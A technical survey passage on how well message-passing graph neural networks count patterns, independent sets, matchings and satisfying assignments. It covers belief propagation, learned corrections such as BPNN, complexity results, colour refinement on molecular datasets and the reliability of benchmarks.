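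Such large numbers are hard to fit directly with a regression model, so networks predict the natural logarithm, which is 20.3 for 654,729,075. An error of 1 in the logarithm means that the estimate is too high or too low by a factor of 2.7, and an error of 5 means a factor of 148. Logarithms suit these counts better than they suit star counts because, if a graph consists of two separate parts, its number of independent sets is the product of the parts' numbers. The logarithms therefore add up, and a sum readout can perform this addition. However, the logarithm of zero is undefined, and some of these counts are zero. The ring of six has two perfect matchings and the two triangles have none, so an MPNN, which cannot separate these graphs, cannot tell whether a perfect matching exists.

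### Belief propagation

Many learned counters build on belief propagation (BP), a message-passing algorithm much older than MPNNs. It estimates sums of the form

$$Z=\sum_{x}\prod_a f_a(x_a)$$

where x runs over all assignments of values to the variables, and each factor f_a depends on only a few of them. Physicists call Z the partition function. To count independent sets, let a node's variable be 1 if the node is in the set and 0 if not, and give every edge a factor that is 0 if both ends are 1, and 1 otherwise. Each independent set then adds 1 to Z, and every other set adds 0. For a formula, each clause becomes a factor that is 1 if the assignment satisfies it.

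On the path A–B–C, node A sends B two numbers. The first is 2, because A can be in or out of the independent set if B is out, and the second is 1, because A must be out if B is in. Node C sends the same numbers. B multiplies them, which gives 2 · 2 = 4 sets without B and 1 · 1 = 1 set with B, for a total of 5. This works on every tree, because once B's state is fixed, its branches don't affect each other. A message from A to B must leave out whatever B sent to A earlier, or B would count its own information twice, but ordinary MPNNs don't leave it out.

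On a graph with cycles, the nodes repeat the updates until the messages stop changing, and a formula called the Bethe approximation turns them into an estimate. If all n nodes have degree d and all messages are equal, the calculation for independent sets is short:

$$r=\frac{1}{(1+r)^{d-1}},\qquad p=\frac{r}{1+r},\qquad Z_{\text{BP}}=\frac{(1+p)^n}{(1-p^2)^m}$$

Here m is the number of edges, and r is the weight a message gives to its sender being in the set, relative to being out. For a triangle, r = 1/(1 + r), so r = 0.618 and p = 0.382, and the estimate is 4.24. The correct count is 4: the empty set and the three single nodes. Multiplying the messages from B and C at A assumes that these two nodes are independent, although they share an edge and cannot both be in the set.

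| Graph | Independent sets | BP estimate | Error in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of three nodes | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ring of six | 18 | 17.94 | 0.003 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4.24 | 0.06 |
| Two separate triangles | 16 | 17.94 | 0.11 |
| Complete graph, 20 nodes | 21 | 80 | 1.3 |
| Complete graph, 100 nodes | 101 | 7,500 | 4.3 |

BP gives the same estimate for the two triangles and the ring, as an MPNN must. This causes little error here, because the true counts differ by only an eighth.

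For a ring of n nodes, the BP estimate of the number of independent sets is 1.618ⁿ, and the true count is 1.618ⁿ + (−0.618)ⁿ. The missing term comes from messages that travel all the way around the ring, and it shrinks quickly as the ring gets longer. *Beyond Belief Propagation* (2025) shows that, in general, the exact value is the BP estimate plus one contribution for every loop or combination of loops in the graph. Sparse random graphs have few short cycles, so the correction is small. A complete graph with 20 nodes contains 1,140 triangles and 14,535 four-cycles, and their contributions add up to a large correction. The size of the correction also depends on how strongly neighbours constrain each other, and for independent sets the constraint is absolute because two adjacent nodes can never both be in the set.

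Researchers are still improving BP without learning. *Stochastic Loop Corrections to Belief Propagation for Tensor Network Contraction* (2026) estimates the loop contributions for models in which every edge has a symmetric factor. *Adaptive Variational Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025) adjusts the weights in the Bethe approximation to each model. This adjustment greatly improved estimates of Z for models in which some neighbours tend to agree and others to differ.

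### Teaching belief propagation to correct itself

Kuck, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Belief Propagation Neural Networks*, kept BP's messages and trained a network, BPNN, to correct them. Users of BP often damp the updates, moving each message only part of the way to its new value. BPNN replaces damping with a neural network that takes the changes in all messages as input. With a suitable restriction on that network, BPNN can converge only to fixed points of BP, so it remains exact on trees. An optional last layer replaces the Bethe approximation with two small networks, one for variables and one for factors. Their weights can be initialized to reproduce BP, so training can start from BP instead of from scratch.

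On grids of 100 variables in which neighbours tend to agree, Kuck and colleagues trained BPNN on 50 examples. BP failed to converge on 6 of the 50 test grids. On the other 44, its root mean squared error in the logarithm was 7.2, a factor of 1,300, while BPNN's was 0.97. Another task used graphs of 15 nodes in two communities, with an edge probability of 0.93 within a community and 0.067 between them. The errors there were 11.1 for BP, 7.9 for GIN and 4.2 for BPNN, and even BPNN's is a factor of about 60. When Kuck and colleagues made BPNN count returning messages twice, as an MPNN does, and removed one of its symmetries, its error rose to 8.4. Removing the symmetry alone raised it to 5.6, so most of the increase came from double counting.

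For model counting, they trained a separate BPNN on each family of formulas. The table gives typical errors in the logarithm. F2 and ApproxMC3 are approximate counters that need no training, and the percentages show how many formulas they finished within 5,000 seconds:

| Formulas | BPNN | BPNN, double counting | F2 | ApproxMC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis, "or_50" | 0.30 | 2.2 | 2.4 (100%) | 0.07 (89%) |
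| Medical diagnosis, "or_100" | 0.51 | 2.4 | 2.4 (100%) | 0.06 (73%) |
| Software constraints, "blasted" | 4.2 | 6.6 | 2.4 (84%) | 0.04 (80%) |
| Grid networks, "75" | 1.4 | 0.36 | 2.0 (100%) | 0.04 (92%) |
| Grid networks, "90" | 2.2 | 1.6 | 12.4 (68%) | 0.03 (16%) |

When ApproxMC3 finished, it was far more accurate than any other method, but BPNN was much faster. On "or_50", BPNN was typically 3,689 times as fast as ApproxMC3 when it processed 103 formulas at once on a graphics processor, but 32 times as fast on an ordinary processor. On the software constraints, BPNN's error was slightly larger on the training formulas (4.4) than on new ones, so it did not fit even the formulas it had trained on.

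Double counting reduced BPNN's error on both families of grid networks and increased it everywhere else, most of all on formulas harder than those in the training set. When Kuck and colleagues trained on the software constraints that an exact counter solved fastest and tested on the slowest, the typical error in the natural log of the count was 10 without double counting and 949 with it. An error of 949 means the estimated count was off by a factor of 10⁴¹².

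They also adapted NeuroSAT, a standard graph neural network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable, to predict the logarithm of the count. They report that it achieved no "non-trivial learning", but give no figures. This is weak evidence about what MPNNs can do, because each training set had only 9 to 73 formulas and NeuroSAT, unlike BPNN, had no counting algorithm built in. Standard networks did learn on the other tasks. GIN matched BPNN on grids like those in training and fell behind only on larger or differently distributed ones.

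Later work has kept the link to BP. Zhang and Lai (2025), in *Attn-JGNN*, group variables and clauses into overlapping clusters, arranged so that messages between clusters go around fewer cycles. Larger clusters make the estimate more accurate but need more computation. Attention weights then decide which messages matter most, both within clusters and between them. Zhang and Lai used 46,200 formulas, 60% of them for training, and compared Attn-JGNN with F2 and with NSNet, a network from 2022 built on plain BP. These are the typical errors in the logarithm:

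| Formulas | F2 | NSNet | Attn-JGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT | 2.13 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| Random 3-SAT, minimal backbone | 2.42 | 2.45 | 1.66 |
| Random 3-SAT, controlled backbone | 2.37 | 1.68 | 1.20 |
| Graph colouring, "flat" | 2.40 | 2.14 | 1.96 |
| Graph colouring, "morphed" | 2.66 | 1.37 | 0.96 |

The best error, 0.96, still corresponds to a factor of 2.6 in the count. The clusters without attention reduced NSNet's error on random 3-SAT only from 1.57 to 1.42, about a third of the total improvement.

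On a separate set of formulas from practical applications, Attn-JGNN was less accurate than ApproxMC3 but gave close estimates for counts above e¹⁰⁰⁰, where ApproxMC3 ran out of time. Zhang and Lai kept only formulas that an exact counter, DSharp, could solve within the same 5,000-second limit. Kuck and colleagues did the same, which left fewer than half of the available formulas. Both papers show that a network can be faster than an exact counter, but neither shows that it is accurate on formulas the exact counter cannot solve in time.

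### A formula that is easier to count

An MPNN had already done well at a closely related task. In *Learning to Reason*, Abboud, Ceylan and Lukasiewicz (2020) trained the network, Neural#DNF, on formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula joins clauses with "or", as in "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)", and an assignment satisfies it by satisfying any one clause. The model counters above work on conjunctive normal form (CNF), where an assignment must satisfy every clause.

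Neural#DNF has a node for each variable, each variable's negation, each clause and the whole formula. It sums messages over neighbours for eight rounds. Given the probability that each variable is true, it predicts the logarithm of the probability that the formula is true. It came within 0.02 of the reference probability for 87.4% of new formulas and within 0.1 for 99.95%. Its training formulas had at most 5,000 variables, but it still came within 0.1 for 94.8% of formulas with 15,000.

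The count is easy to approximate because the assignments that satisfy a single clause are easy to count. The formula above has four variables, and each clause fixes two of them, which leaves 4 assignments per clause and 8 entries in the combined list. The assignment with all variables true appears twice, so the count is 7. To estimate this without checking all assignments, an algorithm can pick random entries from the list and check whether an earlier clause already covers them. The fraction of entries that are new, multiplied by the length of the list, gives the count, here 7/8 · 8 = 7. With m clauses, no assignment can appear more than m times, so at least 1/m of the entries are new and a moderate number of samples is enough. Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Neal Madras turned this idea into an algorithm with a guaranteed relative error, and Abboud and colleagues used it to label 100,000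 training formulas.

No such shortcut exists for CNF. An estimate with bounded relative error must be 0 if the count is 0 and positive otherwise, so computing one would also decide whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. For the same reason, nobody can label 100,000 difficult CNF formulas without a lot of computation.

The error measure also favours Neural#DNF. In a formula with 100 variables, each equally likely to be true or false, an error of 0.02 in the probability can mean the count is off by 2.5 × 10²⁸ assignments. With 75 clauses of 34 variables, the correct probability is below 5 × 10⁻⁹, so a network that always answered 0 would pass. Abboud and colleagues report near-perfect scores for clauses of 13, 21 and 34 variables, where the probabilities are close to zero. In the larger formulas with 13-variable clauses, the probabilities were no longer all close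 to zero, and accuracy at an error threshold of 0.1 was only 82.5%. The good scores at clause widths of 3, 5 and 8 are better evidence that the network learned to count.

### What no fast algorithm can do

Exact counting of perfect matchings, independent sets and satisfying assignments is #P-complete, so it is thought to be hard for any algorithm, not only for neural networks. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions that can each be checked in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one #P-complete problem would give one for every problem in the class, and hardly anyone expects such an algorithm to exist. A message-passing network with a fixed number of layers runs in polynomial time, so this hardness is an obstacle to exact counts in addition to the limits of colour refinement.

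High density does not remove this obstacle for matchings. El Maalouly and Wang (2022), in *Counting Perfect Matchings in Dense Graphs Is Hard*, start from a bipartite graph, whose nodes form two sides with edges only between them. Counting its perfect matchings is already #P-complete. If each side has n nodes, the proof goes like this:

1. Add i extra nodes to each side and join all nodes on the same side, which makes each side a clique.
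2. A perfect matching of the new graph uses some number j of the original edges. The n + i − j nodes left on each side pair up within their clique, in a known number of ways.
3. The number of perfect matchings is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers of matchings with 0, 1, …, n edges in the original graph.
4. Repeat this for i = 0 to n. The n + 1 equations determine all n + 1 unknown numbers, including the number of perfect matchings in the original graph.

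The new graphs contain about half of all possible edges or more, so a fast exact counter for dense graphs would work for every bipartite graph. Independent sets are trivial to count in these graphs, because any three nodes include two on the same side, which share an edge. The only independent sets are therefore the empty set, the single nodes and the pairs of nodes not joined by an edge.

For approximation, the order reverses. Jain, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Counting and Sampling via Local Central Limit Theorems*, describe what randomised algorithms can achieve. Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair found one that approximates the number of matchings of all sizes in any graph, to any required relative error in polynomial time. For independent sets, there is a threshold. If a set with k nodes has weight λᵏ and Δ is the maximum degree, approximation is possible below

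$$\lambda_c(\Delta)=\frac{(\Delta-1)^{\Delta-1}}{(\Delta-2)^{\Delta}}$$

and impossible above it unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could solve every NP-complete problem quickly. Ordinary counting has λ = 1. The threshold is 1.05 for Δ = 5 and 0.76 for Δ = 6, so counting becomes hard to approximate at a maximum degree of 6.

On a regular graph, each round of BP multiplies a small disturbance in the messages by −(d − 1)p. At degree 5 this factor is −0.98, so the disturbance slowly fades. At degree 6 it is −1.11, so undamped messages oscillate without settling. Hardness therefore sets in at low degrees, which even very sparse graphs can have, so edge density alone does not predict it.

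Perfect matchings remained the exception among matchings for decades. Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda solved the bipartite case, but in 2021 Jain and colleagues still called approximation in general graphs an outstanding open problem. OpenAI solved it in September 2026, and Liu and Meng (2026) shortened the argument in *A simplified proof of the FPRAS for counting perfect matchings*. The algorithm starts with the complete graph, where the count is known, and gradually lowers the weights of edges that the input graph lacks. At each step it draws random matchings to estimate how much the total weight falls. It runs in polynomial time, but the central inequality in Liu and Meng's proof allows a factor of (10n)⁸⁰, about 10¹⁸⁴ for 20 nodes, so the guarantee has no practical use. The algorithm may perform much better than the proof guarantees.

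### Lower bounds that lost their support

Many papers go beyond #P-hardness and give lower bounds on the time a problem takes. These bounds often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for CNF formulas with three variables per clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time for $n$ variables as $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ times a polynomial, so the exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$.

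This also covers independent sets, because if every edge uv becomes the clause "not u or not v", the satisfying assignments are exactly the independent sets. They too can therefore be counted in less than exponential time on every graph. One of the bounds that no longer have support is for small patterns, and it said that the time to find a clique of k nodes must grow roughly like n to a power proportional to k. As Fortnow points out, the bounds may still be true, but ETH no longer gives a reason to believe them. The #P-completeness results and the threshold at degree 6 never depended on ETH.

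*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis from 1990. Under its counting version, no algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a CNF formula of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this, and many of the old bounds still hold with a slightly smaller exponent.

None of this makes counting faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries all assignments whenever a formula has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula a computer could store.

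## Surveys of real datasets, where plain networks often count well

Ordinary MPNNs often count patterns accurately on collections of molecules. These patterns include rings, even though worst-case theorems show that no MPNN can count rings on every graph. Pellizzoni and colleagues measured this accuracy on seven datasets and worked out conditions under which MPNNs should count accurately.

### Fourteen patterns in seven sets of molecules

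Their network had four layers with sum aggregation and states of 512 numbers. It received only the type of each atom and, where available, the type of each bond. They removed all other atom features, because some of these reveal directly whether an atom belongs to a ring of six. To choose patterns, they ran a search program for arrangements that occur in at least 25% of the molecules. They kept all such trees with five or six nodes and all such patterns with a cycle and six or seven nodes, and added the ring of five. Atom types are part of each pattern. The network trained on 80% of each dataset, and the errors are relative to the true counts:

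| Dataset | Molecules | Average number of atoms | Error, best to worst pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | 30 | 0.007 to 0.167 |
| ZINC | 12,000 | 23 | 0.005 to 0.029 |
| Peptides-func | 15,535 | 151 | 0.000 to 0.029 |
| MCF-7 | 27,770 | 26 | 0.008 to 0.031 |
| ogbg-molhiv | 41,127 | 26 | 0.001 to 0.021 |
| ogbg-molpcba | 437,929 | 26 | 0.000 |
| PCQM-Contact | 529,434 | 30 | 0.000 to 0.006 |

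Many of the true counts are zero, which makes low errors easier to reach. A network that always outputs 0 has an error of 1 on every molecule that contains the pattern and 0 on every other, so its average error equals the share of molecules with the pattern, or 0.25 if a quarter of them contain it. The worst results on Mutagenicity, 0.161 and 0.167, may therefore not be much better than always outputting 0, but most of the other errors are far too small to explain this way.

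The errors are largest on the smallest dataset and almost vanish on the two largest. This suggests a shortage of training data, but the network also took many more training steps on the larger datasets because it made 300 passes through every dataset.

The experiment also avoids the problem of large targets. Pellizzoni and colleagues treated counting as classification, with one class for every count from zero to the largest in the training set, so the network could not be wrong by a factor of thousands or predict a count higher than those it had seen. A second score measures, for each pair of counts, how well the network distinguishes molecules with one count from molecules with the other. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. On ogbg-molpcba, where every average error rounds to 0.000, this score is between 0.90 and 1.00. Rare counts affect this score much more than they affect the average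 error, so the remaining mistakes are probably concentrated in molecules with unusual counts.

### Separating whole graphs

These datasets contain no pairs like the two triangles and the ring, which is the simplest possible explanation for why plain networks often count well on them. After one round, colour refinement separates between 82% and 100% of the distinct graphs in each dataset. After three rounds the lowest figure is 98.3%, for Peptides-func, and at convergence it separates all the distinct graphs in each of the seven datasets. Such pairs do exist in chemistry, for example decalin and bicyclopentyl, but they are rare.

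Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, had found much the same on eleven older datasets. In five collections of social networks without node labels, some of them dense, a single round separated all the distinct graphs. Without labels, one round only compares the lists of degrees, so no two distinct graphs in any of these collections have the same list. The hardest dataset was MUTAG, a set of 188 small molecules, where one round identified 32% of the distinct graphs and three rounds identified 96%.

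Zopf also checked whether trained networks can use this information. He fitted one-layer networks to each dataset's class labels and measured accuracy on the same graphs, so the networks only had to memorise. On COLLAB, which contains 5,000 graphs without node labels, the best accuracy that colour refinement allows after one round is 98.0%. A simple network that received the number of nodes of each colour as input reached 97.9%, but GIN reached only 76.2%. On REDDIT-M-5K the limit is 100%, and GIN reached 57.3%. GAT stayed near chance on most of the datasets without node labels, as expected, because it averages identical states. This does not explain GIN's results, since GIN can represent everything that colour refinement distinguishes.

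Being able to separate graphs is not enough to count patterns in them accurately. One round separates the graphs in IMDB-BINARY, yet in Fu and Wang's tests GIN counted patterns there no better than a constant guess.

### From whole graphs to neighbourhoods

A network that separates whole graphs can count by storing one answer per graph, which is useless for a new graph. Pellizzoni and colleagues therefore looked for a condition on the surroundings of single nodes. Their argument has four steps:

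1. Write the count as a sum of local counts. Choose one node p of the pattern, and for each node u of the graph, count the copies in which p lands on u. If every node of the pattern lies within k edges of p, this local count depends only on u's neighbourhood of radius k, meaning all nodes within k edges of u and all edges among them. A triangle needs k = 1, and a ring of six needs k = 3.
2. Unfold the graph from u into a tree. Follow each edge to a fresh copy of the neighbour, continue from there, and never go straight back along the edge just used. This tree is the universal cover. Two nodes have the same colour after ℓ rounds exactly when their universal covers agree down to depth ℓ.
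3. Require that the colour reveals the neighbourhood. A set of graphs is (ℓ, k)-identifiable if any two nodes with the same colour after ℓ rounds also have the same neighbourhood of radius k.
4. Store one number per colour, namely the local count that belongs to it, and add these numbers over all nodes.

The third step requires more than separating graphs. A triangle and a ring of six have different numbers of nodes, so colour refinement separates them immediately. But both unfold into the same endless path, so all nine nodes have the same colour. Any number the network stores for that colour will be wrong for either the triangle or the ring.

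Suppose η different colours occur in the dataset after ℓ rounds. The network in the proof has ℓ layers and a separate entry in each state for every colour, so its number of parameters is proportional to ℓη². Its output is a weighted sum of the numbers of nodes with each colour. Learning the η weights requires a number of training examples roughly proportional to η, however large the graphs are. For example, a molecule with ten times as many atoms is no harder if its atoms have the same kinds of surroundings.

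The next table gives the share of nodes that Pellizzoni and colleagues found to be identified after k + 2 rounds, and in brackets the share of molecules in which every node is identified:

| Dataset | Radius 1, 3 rounds | Radius 2, 4 rounds | Radius 3, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 99.7% (97.3%) | 99.2% (93.2%) | 99.4% (94.9%) |
| ZINC | 99.6% (93.4%) | 99.5% (93.4%) | 99.8% (97.0%) |
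| Peptides-func | 100.0% (100.0%) | 100.0% (100.0%) | 99.3% (55.1%) |
| MCF-7 | 99.6% (96.0%) | 99.5% (93.7%) | 99.6% (95.4%) |
| ogbg-molhiv | 99.8% (97.9%) | 99.6% (94.5%) | 99.6% (96.3%) |
| ogbg-molpcba | 99.2% (90.5%) | 98.9% (86.1%) | 98.8% (86.1%) |
| PCQM-Contact | 99.1% (87.0%) | 97.3% (80.5%) | 97.5% (84.1%) |

Colour refinement identifies at least 97% of nodes in every dataset, but the share of molecules with every node identified is much lower in some cases. In Peptides-func, 0.7% of nodes remain unidentified at radius 3. With 151 atoms per molecule, that is an average of about one node per molecule, and 45% of the molecules contain at least one. The two extra rounds also matter, because colour refinement identifies only 32% to 88% of the nodes after k rounds.

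An unidentified node doesn't have to cause an error. If two atoms anywhere in the dataset share a colour but have different neighbourhoods, all atoms of that colour are classed as unidentified. A network that stores the usual local count for that colour is wrong only for the rare exceptions. This probably helps explain why four layers were enough for patterns such as the ring of six, which has radius 3, even though four rounds fully identify only 14% of the molecules in Peptides-func and 78% of those in ZINC at that radius.

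The actual numbers make the argument about training data less convincing. After three rounds, ZINC has 70,302 colours but only 12,000 molecules. Colours outnumber molecules in five of the seven datasets, so the theorem does not guarantee enough data to learn from. For ZINC, the network in the proof would also need on the order of 15 billion parameters, far more than four layers of width 512 contain, so the trained network must rely on something more compact than one entry per colour.

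Peptides-func fits the theory much better. Peptides are chains of a few kinds of building block, and after three rounds the dataset has only 1,308 colours for 2.3 million atoms. The number of colours also grows more slowly than the amount of data. Ogbg-molpcba has more than ten times as many molecules as ogbg-molhiv, but less than twice as many colours after three rounds. After six rounds it has 5.6 times as many, so deeper networks lose some of this advantage.

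### Colours that keep a tree from folding up

Storing a number for each colour would work for any local function, not just counting. Pellizzoni and colleagues also designed an algorithm for tree patterns that an MPNN can reproduce layer by layer. It changes the recursive formula for tree homomorphisms to exclude maps that send different pattern nodes to the same graph node.

The idea comes from colour coding, which Noga Alon, Raphael Yuster and Uri Zwick introduced in 1995. It colours the graph's nodes at random and searches for copies of the pattern whose nodes all have different colours, since two nodes with different colours cannot be the same node. The new algorithm uses the colours from colour refinement instead, because an MPNN can compute those itself.

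As an example, take the path a–b–c–d and the graph that consists of a triangle A, B, C with a fourth node D attached to C. Colour refinement gives A and B the same colour, say grey, and makes C black and D white. With b as the root of the path, the algorithm works like this:

1. Every node can take the role of d.
2. A node in the role of c passes on the colours of its neighbours as candidates for d. Node A passes on grey, for B, and black, for C.
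3. A node in the role of b picks two different neighbours for a and c. It accepts a candidate for d only if its colour differs from b's own colour and from that of a.

Suppose C is b, D is a and A is c. C accepts the grey candidate, which gives the true path D–C–A–B, and rejects the black one, which is C itself. If B is a instead, C also rejects the grey candidate, because the "path" would be B–C–A–B. Over the whole graph, the algorithm accepts four assignments, which are the two true paths read in both directions. The sum over degrees in the formula for three-edge paths is 5 here and must be corrected for the triangle to give 2.

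The algorithm finds exactly the copies that Pellizzoni and colleagues call quite-colourful. In such a copy, no node has the same colour as its grandparent in the tree, and no two nodes three or more edges apart in the pattern share a colour. Siblings may share one, because the algorithm already chooses different neighbours for them. In an unlabelled ring of six, all nodes have the same colour, so the algorithm rejects every path. If one carbon in the ring is replaced with nitrogen, two rounds colour the other atoms by their distance from it. The algorithm then accepts eight of the twelve correct assignments, so it still undercounts by a third.

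In ZINC and MCF-7, nearly all copies of the tested trees are quite-colourful after three rounds. But one tree pattern in Peptides-func has no quite-colourful copies after any number of rounds, even though the trained network's error on that dataset never exceeded 0.029. Pellizzoni and colleagues leave open how a network can count such patterns.

Plain networks may count well on molecules partly because molecules have few short cycles. A tree pattern can fold back on itself only by turning around or by going around a cycle. If every cycle in the graph has at least 2h + 1 nodes, where h is the height of the tree, comparing each node's colour with its grandparent's is enough to detect folding. In many organic molecules the smallest ring has five atoms, so this condition holds for trees of height 2. Dense graphs contain many triangles and four-cycles, so the shortcut does not work for them.

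Pellizzoni and colleagues also tested the theory on two sets of 2,000 generated graphs. In each set, all the graphs contain the same stars, so counting stars would not help, and each node's label is its degree. The graphs in the first set have 32 nodes, 39 edges and no cycle shorter than five, and the network's errors on the tested patterns ranged from 0.000 to 0.090. Those in the second set have 96 nodes, 120 edges and no restriction on cycles, and the errors ranged from 0.000 to 0.138. These graphs are about as sparse as molecules, so the test does not extend the result to dense graphs.

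### More neighbours, more kinds of neighbourhood

Molecules are an easy case because they have about one edge per node, a carbon atom rarely has more than four neighbours, and the types of atoms and bonds break many symmetries. The number of possible colours grows quickly with a node's degree. If each neighbour can have one of ten colours, four neighbours can form 715 different multisets of colours, and fifty can form about 12.6 billion.

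A greater variety of node colours makes identification easier but learning harder. In dense random graphs, almost every node soon has its own colour, so (ℓ, k)-identifiability holds trivially. But 5,000 such graphs with 100 nodes each would have close to 500,000 colours, and a new graph would add about 100 that are new to the network, so local counts stored for each colour would be useless for that graph.

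Privacy researchers have measured this variety in unlabelled networks, because a person with a unique neighbourhood is easier to identify in anonymised data. *Privacy and Uniqueness of Neighborhoods in Social Networks* (2020) shows that in Erdős–Rényi graphs, the share of nodes with a unique neighbourhood rises with the average degree until it reaches 100%. At low densities, a node's neighbours have no edges among themselves, so only its degree can distinguish its neighbourhood. As density rises, triangles appear and give neighbourhoods more ways to differ.

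*The effect of distant connections on node anonymity in complex networks* (de Jong, van der Loo and Takes, 2023) extended the measurement to larger radii and real networks. In three random graph models, almost all nodes had a unique neighbourhood of radius 2 once the average degree exceeded about five, and this changed little in larger graphs. The exception is a nearly complete graph, where all neighbourhoods look alike. Real networks with higher degrees or densities also tended to have more unique nodes. In a social network of 2,539 people with about four edges per node, 33% of nodes were unique at radius 1 and 98% at radius 2.

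These figures set a minimum for η. If colour refinement identifies neighbourhoods of radius 2, each different neighbourhood needs at least one colour of its own, so the social network needs about 2,500 colours for 2,539 nodes. Peptides-func needs only 4,704 colours, after four rounds, for its 2.3 million atoms. Some large networks are less varied than the social network. In a Twitter network that de Jong and colleagues examined, 80% of the nodes have the same neighbours as some other node, so their neighbourhoods cannot be unique. Neither study trained a neural network, and no one has tested whether neural networks count worse on graphs with more varied neighbourhoods.

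### Measuring difficulty instead of possibility

Some researchers conclude from such surveys that expressiveness is the wrong thing to study. In *What Expressivity Theory Misses*, Kemper, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2025) object that the theory focuses on rare counterexamples and on the hardest possible task, telling all graphs apart. They add that its positive results assume information passes perfectly through any number of layers, and that knowing whether a network can do a task doesn't show how hard the task is to learn.

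Real networks lose information because a node's state is a vector of fixed size, while the number of nodes whose information has to fit into it can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In a tree where every node has three neighbours, 48 nodes lie exactly five steps from any given node. With ten neighbours, there are 65,610. Compressing information from so many nodes into one vector is known as over-squashing, and in practice little of what a distant node sends affects the result.

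Kemper and colleagues model this with a version of colour refinement in which messages can get lost. A message to a node with d neighbours survives with probability 1/(d + 1), independently of all others, and a lost message leaves a blank. The extra 1 stands for the message a node sends to itself, which can also get lost. They define the message passing complexity of a task f at a node v as

$$\text{MPC}(f,v)=-\ln P(\text{the final colour of } v \text{ suffices to determine } f(v))$$

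If the colour doesn't determine the answer even when every message arrives, the complexity is infinite, so the measure retains all the impossibility results. Otherwise it is finite. Suppose every node has three neighbours, and the network must output at v the label of a node five steps away, with only one route between them. All five messages on the route survive with probability 1/4⁵, so the complexity is 6.9. Adding a virtual node with an edge to every other node creates a route of two steps. In a graph with 50 nodes, both messages on that route survive with probability 1/50 · 1/5, which lowers the complexity to 5.5, even though a virtual node does not help a network separate any more graphs.

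Their experiments compare the measure with the accuracy of trained networks on three tasks. In the first, the network had to output each node's own initial label. Most networks got worse as they gained layers, and also as the degree of the graph increased. GraphSAGE and CIN, a network that adds extra nodes for edges and rings, remained perfect because they can learn to preserve a node's own state, an ability the measure does not account for. In the second task, the network had to output, for a given node, the label of another node up to five steps away. With five layers, every architecture except the one with a virtual node failed at distance five, although all can represent the solution.

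The third task is closest to counting. Each node in a ring had to list the labels of all nodes in that ring, in graphs of 50 nodes where every node has a different label and four neighbours. One round of colour refinement separates all such graphs, so expressiveness cannot explain any failure. Standard networks still did much worse than GSN, FragNet and CIN, which all use information about rings that an ordinary algorithm finds beforehand. For a standard network, the complexity of the task is at least s ln r, where s is the number of nodes in the ring and r is the number of neighbours each node has. For a ring of six nodes, this bound rises from 6.6 with 3 neighbours per node to 23.5 with 50. The bound assumes no other cycle is nearby, which is almost never true in dense graphs, but the trend suggests that rings are harder to find when nodes have many neighbours.

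The measure leaves out other reasons why counting fails. Counting the 3-stars centred at a node has a complexity of zero at any degree, because blanks still count as messages and reveal the number of neighbours. Yet trained networks make large errors on stars around hubs. Kemper and colleagues deliberately exclude this problem because learning a polynomial of high degree is hard for any neural network. They also treat sums and means alike, although adding neighbours weakens each neighbour's message in a mean but not in a sum.

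The dispute matters most for rings in molecules. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, agrees that data or other problems are often the bottleneck, but maintains that limited expressiveness is what holds networks back on molecular properties that depend on counting rings. Results on ZINC seem to support this at first. The task there is to predict a chemical score that depends partly on the number of rings, and Kemper and colleagues compared the errors with the complexity of the ring task for rings of six:

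| Network | Complexity of the ring task | Error on ZINC |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 7.3 | 0.53 |
| GraphSAGE | 7.3 | 0.40 |
| GCN | 7.3 | 0.37 |
| GSN | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| FragNet | 3.2 | 0.078 |
| CIN | 2.9 | 0.077 |

The networks with ring information perform far better. But colour refinement separates all distinct molecules in this dataset, so a standard network with enough layers could in principle answer correctly for each one. Kemper and colleagues therefore attribute the advantage to how easily a network can find a ring, and their ring experiment with unique labels makes that plausible. Limited expressiveness could still contribute in a network with few layers, because four rounds of colour refinement leave 22% of the ZINC molecules with at least one unidentified neighbourhood of radius 3.

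### How far benchmark scores can be trusted

Comparisons like this also depend on how carefully each network was tuned. In *Position*, a critique of graph-learning benchmarks, Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) retrained GINE, a version of GIN with bond features, on a large molecular dataset. For years, papers had cited an error of 0.1195 for GINE, against 0.083 to 0.091 for newer graph transformers. With more layers, more parameters and better settings, GINE's error fell to 0.0913, which removed most of the transformers' apparent advantage. The gap between standard and ring-aware networks on ZINC is a factor of at least three, much larger than the improvement from tuning here, but tuning could explain smaller differences between architectures.

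Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also replaced the bonds in three molecular datasets with edges from a fixed type of regular graph unrelated to the molecules' chemistry. In five of nine comparisons, the networks did as well or better without the real bonds. A good score on such a dataset is therefore no evidence that a network has learned to recognise patterns, let alone count them. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also criticise the field's focus on small two-dimensional molecular graphs, which make up most of the datasets on which plain networks have been shown to count well.
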